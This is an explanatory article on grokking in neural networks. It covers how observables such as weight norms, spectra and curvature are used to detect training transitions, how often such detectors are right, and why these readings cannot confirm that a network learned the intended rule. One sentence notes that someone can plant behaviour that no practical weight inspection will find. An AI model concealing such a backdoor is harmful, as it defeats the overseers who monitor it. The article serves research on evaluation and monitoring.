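# Why changes in a network's weights and norms cannot confirm that it learned the intended behaviour

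## What a training transition is and what an observable measures

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights over thousands or millions of small steps until the function gives good answers on a set of examples. Most of this change is gradual, but sometimes a network reorganizes within a short stretch of training, and its behaviour on new inputs may change too. A training transition is a fairly rapid change in what a network computes or how it computes it.

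Researchers can often tell that a transition has happened without checking how well the network performs. They track an observable, which is a number or short list of numbers computed from the network's weights, gradients, activations (the intermediate values inside the network) or outputs. A sharp move in the observable means that something has probably changed, but it is much weaker evidence that the network has learned what its developers wanted it to learn.

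### Weights, loss and weight decay

At each step of training, a program feeds the network some examples and compares its outputs with the right answers. The loss measures how wrong the outputs were. When a task has a fixed list of possible answers, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the right one. This loss is ln 97, about 4.57, if the network spreads its probability evenly over 97 answers, and close to zero if it puts nearly all its probability on the right answer.

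Gradient descent lowers the loss a little at a time. The program computes the gradient, which has one entry per weight and gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up. It then moves each weight a short way in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. Practical optimizers rescale the gradient in various ways, but the idea is the same.

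Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, regardless of the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, both common in the experiments below, the widely used optimizer AdamW multiplies every weight by 0.999 per step. A weight that received no gradient updates would shrink to about 37% of its original size in 1,000 steps. Weights therefore stay large only if gradient updates keep offsetting the decay.

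The weight norm measures the overall size of the weights. It is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so a network with two weights, 3 and 4, has a norm of 5. Doubling every weight doubles the norm, but flipping the signs of half of them does not change it.

### Addition modulo 97, and the discovery of grokking

Much of this research uses one small task, modular addition. The network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 96 and gives the remainder after dividing by 97, so 50 + 60 gives 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible inputs and 97 possible answers. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) describes modular addition as the most studied function in this area.

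Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, trained networks on a random 40% of these inputs, about 3,764 equations, and held out the other 5,645 or so. A network's training accuracy is the share of training equations it gets right, and its held-out accuracy is the share of held-out equations it gets right. Guessing would score about 1% on either.

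A network can reach perfect training accuracy by memorizing the answers or by learning the rule that produces them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the difference with addition modulo 5. Suppose the training examples are 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table that stores those three answers has zero loss, and so does the rule, but only the rule gives 2 + 4 = 1, which was not among the examples. The stored answers don't help with unseen pairs because, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, the withheld pairs are not "near" the training pairs in any straightforward sense.

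Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found that a network that has settled on the lookup table sometimes does not stay there. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. Each number was an abstract symbol, so the network had no indication that 5 comes after 4. The tasks included addition modulo 97, but their best-known plot shows division modulo 97, with half the table used for training. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up.

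They gave the name "grokking" to a late and often sudden rise in held-out accuracy, long after the network has fitted its training examples. The million-step delay is an extreme case. They turned weight decay off for that plot to show how late generalization can begin. Turning it on more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes they tried.

The same effect appears in the addition runs of Wang and colleagues. Held-out accuracy passed 99% at step 3,398 on average with a weight decay of 1, and by about step 1,528 with a weight decay of 2. Without weight decay, it averaged only about 33% at step 6,000, and some of those runs needed more than 500,000 steps.

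Grokking also depends on the task. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) applied one training recipe to six operations modulo 97. Addition generalized around step 2,900, but two operations that look only slightly more complicated, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, never generalized.

A simpler task makes it easiest to see what happens during the long wait. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) trained a network on strings of thirty 1s and 0s to report whether the first three digits contained an odd number of 1s. The other 27 digits were irrelevant. At first the network memorized its 1,200 training strings, with large weights on all thirty digits. Weight decay then shrank the weights on the irrelevant digits, and held-out accuracy rose sharply when the last of those weights disappeared.

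Most of the weights had moved smoothly from one solution to the other, and the suddenness was largely in the accuracy curve. Zhao gives a general reason to expect this: the probability of the right answer could climb from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example while accuracy stayed at zero, if some wrong answer remained slightly more probable each time. How abrupt a transition looks therefore depends on the quantity plotted, which is one reason to plot something other than accuracy.

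### What an observable is

Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, write the definition as x = φ(s). Here s is the complete state of the training run at a given step (all the weights, plus any memory the optimizer keeps), φ is the measuring function, and x is the single number logged.

The weight norm compresses all of a network's weights into a single number. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, studied modular addition with a network that, for modulus 97, has about 103,000 weights in its three matrices. Their main observable is the square root of the sum of the squares of these weights. The norm rises while the network memorizes, then falls under weight decay. In the modulus-97 runs, it was about 67 when held-out accuracy first reached 90%. Researchers disagree about whether the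 falling norm causes the late generalization or merely accompanies it.

Other observables need more knowledge of the task. Truong and colleagues also measured how strongly a few regular waves dominate the network's internal representation of the numbers, which makes sense only if one already knows that modular addition has a periodic solution. Held-out accuracy is also an observable, since it is computed from the network's outputs. But it requires labelled examples kept out of training, and researchers are mostly interested in observables that don't need them.

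### Three questions about a training run

People easily confuse three questions: whether something changed in the network, whether held-out accuracy rose, and whether the network learned the rule its developers intended. The confusion arises because the answer to all three is yes in the textbook case of grokking.

An observable is best at showing that something changed, but it may not show what changed. Karlov and Kravatskiy computed a measure of complexity from the recent history of the weight norm in image classifiers. The measure fell both when they froze most of a network's layers and when they set half the weights to zero. But freezing concentrated the later weight updates in fewer directions, while zeroing weights spread them over more. They concluded that interpreting such a drop requires an independent measurement.

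The direct way to find out whether held-out accuracy rose is to test the network on examples it has not trained on. Those examples resemble the training examples, so even a perfect score leaves doubt about which rule the network learned. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) showed, with cases from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics, that one training procedure can produce many networks that perform equally well on held-out examples but behave very differently in use. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) attributes the problem to the training objective, which is estimated from examples of one kind and so does not determine how the network performs on other kinds of input.

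Addition modulo 97 hides this problem. The training and held-out equations together make up the entire table, so a network that gets all 9,409 right has the intended rule, because there are no other inputs. A network at 99% held-out accuracy could still miss up to 56 of them. Zhao considers this an advantage of such tasks, since nobody knows the exact rule for many large-scale tasks. It also makes them an unusually favourable setting for trying to infer correctness from a transition.

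The problem returns if both the training and the held-out examples include only pairs whose sum is below 97. The rules "add, and wrap around after 96" and "add, and stop at 96" give the same answer on all 4,753 of these pairs and different answers on the remaining 4,656. A network could therefore learn either rule and score 100% on the held-out examples.

Now suppose that the network learned to stop at 96. It is faulty if the developer wanted clock arithmetic, but correct if the developer wanted to imitate a gauge that sticks at its maximum. The weights are identical in both cases, and so is every observable computed from them. Close study of the weights might reveal which rule the network follows, but determining which rule the developer wanted requires a statement of the intended behaviour made independently of the training run.

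Two more cases show how the answers can combine. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, another 2026 paper, includes runs on sparse parity, a family of tasks like the thirty-digit one above. All 15 runs passed 95% held-out accuracy, but the norm ended higher than it had been at memorization, so a detector waiting for it to fall would not have triggered. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a network that groks and later loses its ability to generalize, while anomalies appear in the spectrum of its weights (the singular values of the weight matrices, or eigenvalues derived from them).

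| Training run | Observable | Held-out accuracy | Intended rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 97, weight decay 1 (Wang and colleagues) | Strong signal around the transition | Passes 99% | Yes, on nearly the whole table |
| The same task without weight decay, first 6,000 steps (Wang and colleagues) | Strongest average peak of the settings compared | About 33% | No |
| Sparse parity (*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*) | No fall in the norm | Above 95% | Probably |
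| Collapse after grokking (*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*) | Anomalies in the weight spectrum | Falls | No longer |
| Addition without wraparound (imagined) | Could show a clear transition | 100% | Depends on what the developers wanted |

The observable in this experiment measures how badly a simple linear model fits recent changes in the network's confidence on its training examples. Its peak averaged 0.78 without weight decay, compared with 0.63 in the runs that grokked with a weight decay of 1. The network's outputs were changing without weight decay, but the higher peak did not mean that it generalized better.

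### Why researchers want observables

Observables are still useful. They are easy to record, since, as Karlov and Kravatskiy note, the optimizer already has the weights and gradients in memory, and logging their norms adds just one number each per logged step. During a plateau like the one in grokking, when loss and accuracy are nearly flat, such a number may be the only sign of whether anything is still changing.

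Some observables also need no test data. Wang and colleagues computed theirs from 100 training examples. This matters more for large language models, which are laborious to evaluate during training because someone has to fine-tune a half-trained model to follow instructions before running most benchmarks on it.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for a way to avoid this problem in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights that sends each input through a selection of specialized subnetworks. The model memorized different groups of training data at different times, and improvement on related benchmarks followed after different delays, so there was no single moment of grokking. Over the same period, the routes that different training examples took through the subnetworks became more alike, and this similarity correlated strongly with later benchmark results.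 A developer could track the similarity with almost no computation, and without a benchmark or the extra fine-tuning.

The most ambitious hope for an observable is that it will give early warning of a transition. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) records the step at which its signal first rises well above its starting level and the step at which held-out accuracy reaches 98% and stays there for three evaluations in a row. If the signal rises first, the gap between the two steps is warning time, which researchers could use to save extra copies of the network or decide whether a stalled run is worth continuing.

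Sudden spikes in the loss can also be predicted. Karlov and Kravatskiy used the recent history of the loss to predict 22 of 23 spikes on new runs. A much simpler measure, the roughness of the loss curve, predicted all 23 with the same rate of false alarms.

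## How transition detectors work and how often they are right

A detector turns an observable into an alarm. Its designer must choose the observable, how often to record it, how to calculate its normal level (the baseline), and how far above the baseline it must rise to trigger the alarm (the threshold). To measure how often the alarm is right, the designer also needs a label for each run, which is a separate verdict on whether and when the transition happened. Wang and colleagues describe all these choices for their modular-addition detector and report its errors in detail, so it makes a good worked example.

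### Building the alarm

The observable comes from the same 100 training equations throughout the run. Every two steps, the program records the log probability that the network gives to the right answer to each equation, which is the negative of the loss on that equation.

The program then reduces the 100 values to 19 quantiles: the value below which 5% of them fall, the value below which 10% fall, and so on up to 95%. Unlike an average, the quantiles preserve the difference between a network that is fairly confident about every equation and one that is certain about half of them and very unsure about the rest.

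Next, the program cuts the run into windows of 500 steps. Within each window it looks for one linear rule that describes how the quantiles evolve:

next state ≈ A × current state

A state is several consecutive recordings joined into one long list, so the rule can use the recent trend as well as the current level. The program finds the matrix A by least squares and keeps only its leading patterns. It then starts from the first state in the window and applies the rule repeatedly to redraw the whole window. The residual compares the redrawn path with the real one:

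residual = size of the errors ÷ size of the recorded values

Both sizes are square roots of sums of squares, so a residual of 0.7 means the errors are 70% as large as the values. If the network's confidence drifts at a steady rate, a linear rule reproduces it well and the residual is low. If confidence starts to change in a new way halfway through the window, no single linear rule fits and the residual rises. This can happen whether confidence rises or falls.

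The alarm fires when the residual exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows. Wang and colleagues chose these two numbers as a rule of thumb and did not tune them on the test runs. They label the transition as the first step at which held-out accuracy passes 99%.

### How often the alarm was right

The main test used 17 runs with fresh random seeds, of which 5 grokked and 12 did not. The alarm fired before the transition on 4 of the 5 grokking runs, a true-positive rate of 0.80, with a median warning of 1,068 steps. On the fifth, it fired only after the transition, and including that run cuts the median warning to 574 steps. The alarm also fired on 6 of the 12 runs that did not grok, a false-alarm rate of 0.50.

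Leaving aside the late one, there were ten alarms and four of them were true. Someone who simply predicted that every run would grok would have been right 5 times out of 17, or 29% of the time, so an alarm raised the chance from 29% to 40%. Moving the threshold did not help much:

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught in time | False alarms | Share of these alarms that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
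| Residual above 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 31% |
| Above 10 times baseline, two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 40% |
| Above 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | 40% |

The share of true alarms also depends on how common the transition is. If b is the share of runs that grok, t the true-positive rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are true = bt ÷ (bt + (1 − b)f)

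Suppose that only one run in twenty groks and the detector works exactly as well as before. The share of alarms that are correct would then be 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.475), or about 8%. A developer watching for a rare transition in a large training run would be closer to this situation than to the one in the experiment.

Wang and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.93. The AUROC is the chance that a grokking run scores higher than a run of the other kind when one of each is picked at random. With 5 runs of one kind and 12 of the other, there are 60 possible pairs, and 0.93 corresponds to ranking 56 of them correctly. But the AUROC does not measure whether an alarm came in time, and it can be calculated without fixing a threshold in advance.

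The hard part was setting the threshold. On another 16 runs with different seeds, 5 of which grokked, the same rule raised almost no alarms, and its true-positive and false-alarm rates were both zero. Wang and colleagues accept that this split does not validate their threshold. Even on the 17 main runs, the 95% interval is 28% to 99.5% for the true-positive rate and 21% to 79% for the false-alarm rate.

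A detector's accuracy also depends on the score it uses. When Wang and colleagues ranked 22 runs by each run's highest residual, the AUROC was 0.41, slightly worse than chance. Ranking them by total weight norm gave 0.98. Only runs with a weight decay of 1 or more grokked in these experiments, which may explain why the norm did so well. Anyone who knew the settings could probably have sorted the runs without a detector.

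A high residual does, however, mark a period when the network is more sensitive to small disturbances. Wang and colleagues changed the weights slightly at different points in the runs with a weight decay of 1. Over the next 1,000 steps, accuracy differed from its undisturbed path by an average of 0.090 if the residual had been high, compared with 0.029 if it had been low. This makes the residual a reasonable guide to where in a run researchers should look more closely. It was less useful for deciding when to intervene. Halving the learning rate whenever the alarm fired did not reliably speed up grokking, and it prevented grokking in one run in ten.

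### What the label contributes

A high residual means only that the network's confidence on 100 training equations stopped following a linear pattern. It is linked to generalization only through runs in which Wang and colleagues also measured held-out accuracy. An alarm is "true" if that accuracy later passed 99% and "false" if it did not. At best, the detector predicts the result of a behavioural test, so it cannot reveal failures that the test misses. If a network reached 99% by a shortcut (a rule that works on examples like the training ones but differs from the intended rule elsewhere), the alarm would still count as true.

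The label also depends on practical choices. Training stopped by step 6,000, so some of the "false" alarms may belong to networks that would have grokked much later. Wang and colleagues excluded runs with a weight decay of 2 because those runs generalized early, and chose the cutoff between early generalization and grokking after seeing where the two groups fell. This is a sensible way to study delayed generalization, but a different cutoff could have changed the counts.

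In one run from *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, the detector's warning time depended heavily on how the transition was labelled. The network had to track how deeply brackets were nested, and at a high learning rate its held-out accuracy swung up and down. The detector fired at step 900, when accuracy first reached 98%, so it gave no warning if that step counts as the transition. Accuracy did not stay at that level for three evaluations in a row until step 11,900, so under a label that requires this, the detector gave 11,000 steps of warning.

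### Curvature, class separation and alignment

The detector in that paper measures the curvature of the loss landscape, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. The program draws two small batches of training examples, A and B. It takes one gradient step on A and then one on B, returns to the starting point, and takes the steps in the opposite order. If the gradients are the same everywhere nearby, both orders lead to the same weights. If they are not, the end points usually differ:

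defect = distance between the two end points ÷ (length of the A step × length of the B step)

The alarm fires when the median of five such measurements exceeds both ten times its early baseline and a fixed floor of 20.

One test used SCAN, a task in which the network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Twelve of 13 runs grokked. The alarm fired before grokking in 11 of them and did not fire in the other. It came between 800 and 112,000 steps early, and the lead time was proportionally longer in slower runs.

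But the long warnings are weak evidence that the detector can predict when a run will grok. In all 11 runs the alarm fired between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking happened anywhere between steps 1,700 and 115,000. If the alarm always fires early, a run that groks late will almost automatically have a long warning. Two runs that differed only in their random seed both set off the alarm at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

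It is also unclear how specific the signal is to grokking. In earlier modular-arithmetic experiments by the same author, Yongzhong Xu, the defect grew 30- to 50-fold in runs that did not grok, well past the tenfold threshold in the alarm rule. Xu's interventions provide better evidence. Suppressing the part of each update that lay outside the network's main directions of movement delayed or prevented grokking on all three kinds of task. Amplifying the defect roughly halved the time to grokking on the bracket task but made no difference in modular arithmetic. This kind of curvature therefore seems to be necessary for grokking but not sufficient.

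Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, looked at how well the network separates different answers internally. The method takes held-out inputs, records the activations just before the output layer, and groups them by right answer:

ILDR = average squared distance between group centres ÷ average squared distance of inputs from their own group's centre

The ratio rises as inputs with the same answer gather and the groups move apart. The alarm fires when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. On modular multiplication, it fired an average of 950 steps before held-out accuracy passed 95%. All eight runs grokked, so the experiment can't provide a false-alarm rate. Calculating the ratio also requires held-out inputs and their correct answers, which are enough to measure held-out accuracy directly. The ratio's possible advantage is that it rises before accuracy does.

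That advantage disappeared when the network trained on 40% of the table instead of 30%, and the alarm came 500 steps late. Golwala attributes the shrinking lead to internal reorganization and generalization happening almost together when data is plentiful. The baseline may also be part of the reason, because the method takes it at step 3,000, exactly when this network passed 95%.

An alarm also did not guarantee that a network would soon generalize. Across five seeds, held-out accuracy 200 steps after the alarm ranged from 7.1% to 99.3%. In another experiment, Golwala cut the learning rate tenfold when the alarm fired. Two of three networks then failed to grok within 20,000 steps, even though their internal groups had separated enough to set off the alarm.

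Shehper and Vaswani (2026), in *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio*, avoid held-out data. They study the network's last matrix, which converts n activations into a score for each possible answer. Any matrix has a set of singular directions, each of which it stretches by its own factor, the singular value. Let pᵢ be direction i's share of the squared singular values, and qᵢ its share of the squared length of the incoming activations. The log-alignment ratio is

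LAR = 1 + ½ logₙ(p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …)

The ratio (LAR) is high when the matrix and the activations concentrate on the same few directions. If both spread evenly over the same k directions, the sum is 1/k, which gives k = n^(2(1 − LAR)). For a network with 128 activations, a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to all 128 directions, 0.65 to about 30 and 0.72 to about 15.

Shehper and Vaswani trained networks on 12 small tasks, eight of which grokked reliably. The ratio rose during training on all 12, so a rise did not by itself indicate generalization. It finished above 0.65 in the networks that grokked and at or below 0.65 in the others. They could identify this threshold because they had also measured held-out accuracy.

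Shehper and Vaswani then trained ten language models with 3 billion parameters on datasets of different sizes. Five of them overfitted, meaning their loss on held-out text began to rise. The ratio fell faster in these five models. The difference between their ratio and that of a model trained on much more varied data closely followed the gap between held-out and training loss. This is useful evidence from a more realistic setting, but Shehper and Vaswani describe it as correlational, and the method needs a comparison run known not to overfit.

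### Whether there is a sharp transition to detect

A detector of sudden changes is most useful when the change is sudden. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a hidden Markov model to divide training into stages automatically. In this statistical model, each saved copy of the network belongs to one of a few unobserved states, each with its own typical measurements. The researchers used 14 measurements of the weights, including norms, variances and singular values, and trained 40 networks per task with different random seeds.

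Networks trained on modular addition took different routes through the states. The time they spent in each state accounted for about 98% of the variation in when held-out accuracy passed 90%. Hu and colleagues calculated this after the runs had finished and point out that it is not a forecast. On two image-classification tasks, the model also divided training into several states, although learning was smooth and all 40 networks passed through the states in the same order. A change of state in such a model therefore does not necessarily mean a sudden change in ability.

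The abruptness of grokking also depends partly on the training setup. When Hu and colleagues added normalization layers to the addition network and used smaller batches, it learned about 30 times faster, and its training runs all followed the same route instead of several different ones.

In a workshop paper on the same method, *Latent State Transitions in Training Dynamics*, they define phase transitions as sharp changes in a performance metric. By that definition, the choice of metric can decide whether there is a transition at all. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this point about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. Their argument is about model size, but the same arithmetic applies to training steps. Suppose that an answer has five digits and the model gets each one right with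 probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p⁵, and the expected number of wrong digits is 5(1 − p):

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Expected wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The last column falls in a straight line, while the middle one stays low and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same contrast in the arithmetic of GPT-3 models. They also found that more than 92% of the sudden abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores.

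Wang and colleagues compute their signal from probabilities but take their label from accuracy, so part of the apparent warning time may simply be the time a gradual improvement takes to show up in accuracy.

However, the choice of metric does not seem to explain every sharp change. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained language models on two multiple-choice benchmarks and replaced accuracy with smoother scores, such as the probability of the right answer. Performance still rose sharply only after the training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including ones based on word length and vocabulary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of emergent abilities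 as contested.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied a stricter test from physics. Transitions in small systems always look somewhat blurred, so physicists check whether they get sharper as the system grows. Bi and colleagues treated the modulus as the system's size and varied the fraction of the addition table used for training. At the end of each run, they measured how strongly the network's internal representations of held-out inputs concentrated in their five leading directions. Their first sweep covered 13 prime moduli from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions, with 50 seeds for each combination, for a total of 6,500 runs.

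The change from diffuse to concentrated representations did become sharper as the modulus grew. To look for a common boundary, Bi and colleagues calculated a ratio that describes the shape of the spread across seeds:

U = 1 − (average of m⁴) ÷ (3 × (average of m²)²)

where m is the concentration measure. If there is a common boundary, the curves of U for different moduli should cross at about the same training fraction. They crossed near 39%, and near 42% in a finer sweep with moduli up to 397.

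Bi and colleagues also tested whether the largest variation between seeds kept growing with the modulus, as it should at a true transition, or levelled off. Continued growth fitted the data better by 16.8 points on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing statistical models. A gap of more than 10 usually counts as strong evidence. But they used a single network design and compared continued growth with only one simple levelling-off curve. They also could not determine whether the transition is continuous or involves a jump between two states.

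Bi and colleagues' result is the best evidence here that grokking involves a real boundary, but the boundary is in the amount of training data. When the training data covers about 40% of the table, a small change in that share makes a large difference to how the finished network represents numbers. They compared networks at the end of training, so the test does not show how quickly any one network reorganizes during training, which is what a detector has to pick up.

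## Why a summary of the weights does not determine what a network does

More test runs and better thresholds would reduce a detector's errors, but two networks could still give the same reading and behave differently.

### The argument

Let θ denote the complete list of a network's weights, φ(θ) an observable's reading, and f the function the network computes, meaning its answer to every possible input. The developers' specification gives the answer they want for each input. The network is correct if f agrees with the specification on every input that matters.

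Now take any rule that uses only φ(θ) to declare a network correct or incorrect. It must give the same verdict on any two networks with the same reading. It can therefore be right about every network only if

φ(θ₁) = φ(θ₂) implies that networks 1 and 2 are both correct or both incorrect

If two networks have the same value of φ but only one behaves correctly, a rule that uses only φ misjudges at least one of them. This is true whether φ is one number, twenty numbers, or the history of those numbers over a whole training run. Statisticians call a property non-identifiable when the available measurements fit more than one value of it.

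Accuracy on the full addition table satisfies the condition, but only because its definition includes the specification, unlike the definitions of norms, spectra and curvature.

### The same function with different norms

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The smallest such network has one weight before the unit and one after it:

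f(x) = w₂ × max(0, w₁x)

If both weights are 2, an input of 3 gives 2 × 6 = 12. Multiplying the first weight by 4 and dividing the second by 4 changes them to 8 and 0.5. An input of 3 still gives 0.5 × 24 = 12, and every other output also stays the same. But the squared norm rises from 2² + 2² = 8 to 8² + 0.5² = 64.25.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this symmetry to challenge the popular idea that networks generalize better when they settle in a flat part of the loss landscape, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. They proved that rescaling can make the landscape around a trained ReLU network arbitrarily sharp without changing any of the network's outputs. For example, suppose the two-weight network is trained on a single data point with input 1 and target 4, and the loss is half the squared error. Both versions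 fit this point perfectly, but the largest curvature of the loss is 8 for the first and 64.25 for the second.

Rescaling can also give a faulty network the same norm as a correct one, which violates the condition above. For example, if the correct network has a norm of 67 and the faulty one has a norm of 50, rescaling a few of the faulty network's units can raise its norm to 67 without changing the mistakes it makes.

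The norm still limits what the network can compute. In the two-weight network, a squared norm of 8 allows an output of 4x, 3x (weights of about 2.58 and 1.16) or −4x (weights of 2 and −2) for positive inputs. It rules out 5x, because the product of two numbers can't exceed half the sum of their squares.

Training itself can produce networks that compute the same function with very different norms, even if nobody rescales the weights by hand. Weight decay works against such rescaling, since 2 and 2 have the smallest norm of any two weights whose product is 4, but it does not make the norm reliable across training runs. *Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) proves this for networks with normalization layers, which cancel out changes in the scale of the weights. Every ordinary run with a fixed learning rate and weight decay has a twin in which the learning rate rises exponentially and the weight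 decay varies to match. The two runs compute the same function at every step, while the norms in the second can grow by orders of magnitude.

That learning-rate schedule is unusual, but Zhang and Louis also found large swings after ordinary changes of settings. They trained an image classifier on pictures of clothing and tracked its path norm, which multiplies the squared weights along each route through the network and adds up the results. Rescaling does not affect the path norm, which is 16 for both versions of the two-weight network. In the classifier, switching from stochastic gradient descent with momentum to Adam, at the same learning rate, cut the path norm from roughly 100,000 to about 0.1 for small training sets, while test error barely changed. In another comparison, after the network had fitted all its training examples, the path norm fell slowly with stochastic gradient descent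 with momentum but rose with Adam. Someone judging progress by the path norm would have drawn opposite conclusions about two networks that generalized about equally well.

### The same readings with different answers

Suppose a developer wants a network to add modulo 97, but an error in the script that writes the answer key makes every answer one too high. The script labels 50 + 60 as 14 instead of 13, and answers that should be 96 become 0. Run A uses the correct key and run B uses the faulty one. Both train on the same pairs in the same order.

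The network's last matrix has one row for each possible answer, and that row produces the answer's score. Start run B with the same weights as run A, but move each row of the last matrix along by one, so that A's row for 13 becomes B's row for 14. Random initialization is equally likely to produce either starting point. One training step then goes as follows:

1. Both networks compute the same activations for 50 + 60. If A gives 13 a probability of 0.9, B gives 14 a probability of 0.9.
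2. The label is 13 in run A and 14 in run B, so the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, in both.
3. The gradients are identical for all the earlier weights. For the last matrix they have the same rows, moved along by one. The gradient norms are therefore equal.
4. The optimizer and weight decay apply the same formula to every weight, wherever it sits in the matrix. After the update, B's weights are still A's weights with the last matrix's rows moved along.

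The same reasoning applies to every later step. The weight norms match throughout because a sum of squares does not depend on the order of its terms. The spectra also match, because the singular values of a matrix W depend only on WᵀW, which is a sum of one contribution from each row, in any order. For example, a matrix with rows (3, 4) and (0, 5) has singular values of about 6.71 and 2.24, and swapping the rows leaves both unchanged.

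All the detectors in the previous section would therefore give the same readings in both runs. If A groks, B groks at the same step, measured against its own answer key. If both reach 100% on their own answer keys, A gets all 9,409 sums right and B gets them all wrong.

Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, call the general property label-permutation equivariance, meaning that training on relabelled data produces the same function with its outputs relabelled in the same way. They note that this holds for gradient descent, Adam and several other optimizers, as long as the last layer's weights start as independent draws from one distribution. When the two runs start from separate random draws, the match is statistical, so the correct key and the faulty key produce the same distribution of readings over many seeds. The argument does not directly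 apply to networks that use the same matrix to read in numbers and score answers, because reordering its rows would also change the inputs.

Run B learned exactly the pattern in its labels, but the labels were wrong. Training labels affect an observable through the loss and the gradients. The developer's intention affects it only as far as the labels express that intention, so an observable can at best indicate that a network has found the pattern in its labels.

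Even an observable that makes good use of the labels has this limit. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025), in *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, measure how closely the update from each training example aligns with the direction of the last layer's weights. Their score is the average alignment, reduced when a few unusual examples have an outsized influence. As a criterion for when to stop training image classifiers, the score matched or beat most methods that set aside a validation set. Computing it added about 2.5 seconds to each pass through a large image collection, compared with 16 seconds to evaluate a validation set made from 1% of the data.

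Hölzl and colleagues also use the alignments to find mislabelled examples, which tend to pull the weights in a different direction from the rest. But an error that is consistent across all the examples does not create this difference. For example, moving every answer up by one moves the rows of the updates and of the weights in the same way, so every alignment stays the same.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of network can deliberately plant behaviour that no practical inspection of the weights will find.

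### Can the weights at least predict held-out accuracy?

Researchers have spent years looking for generalization measures, numbers that predict how well a trained network will do on new examples of the same kind. They calculate these measures using only the network, its training set and sometimes the training procedure. The measures are meant to predict the generalization gap, which is the error on new examples minus the error on the training examples.

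Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 image classifiers. The main comparison used 2,187 combinations of settings, with three options each for seven choices such as depth, learning rate and weight decay. Training stopped when the loss reached about 0.01, so that all the networks fitted their training data about equally well. The researchers then checked whether each measure ranked the networks in the same order as their true generalization gaps. Their score, a rank correlation, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order:

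| Measure | Rank correlation | Approximate share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Bound based on the layers' largest singular values | −0.537 | 23% |
| Weight norm | 0.073 | 54% |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 69% |
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of each weight | 0.484 | 74% |
| For comparison: the true gap plus random noise of about 2 percentage points | 0.714 | 86% |

The weight norm was hardly better than chance at predicting generalization. Sharpness did much better despite its theoretical problems, so rescaling symmetries don't make a measure useless in practice. Networks with higher values of the singular-value bound tended to generalize better, which is the opposite of what the bound implies.

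A measure that predicts generalization well on average can still fail completely for a particular change of settings. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, compared pairs of networks that differed in only one setting and tested whether each of 24 measures predicted which would generalize better. Every measure had at least one change of settings for which its prediction was wrong with every random seed. Most measures could still predict the effect of changing the size of the training set, and norms did better than other measures when the learning rate changed.

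Dziugaite and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain why a norm can track error in one setting but not in another. Multiplying all the classifier's weights by ten changes none of its decisions, but makes a standard norm-based bound on its error ten times larger. The norm results from the data and the training method. It may track the error under ordinary training, but there is no reason to expect it to keep doing so once someone changes the norm directly.

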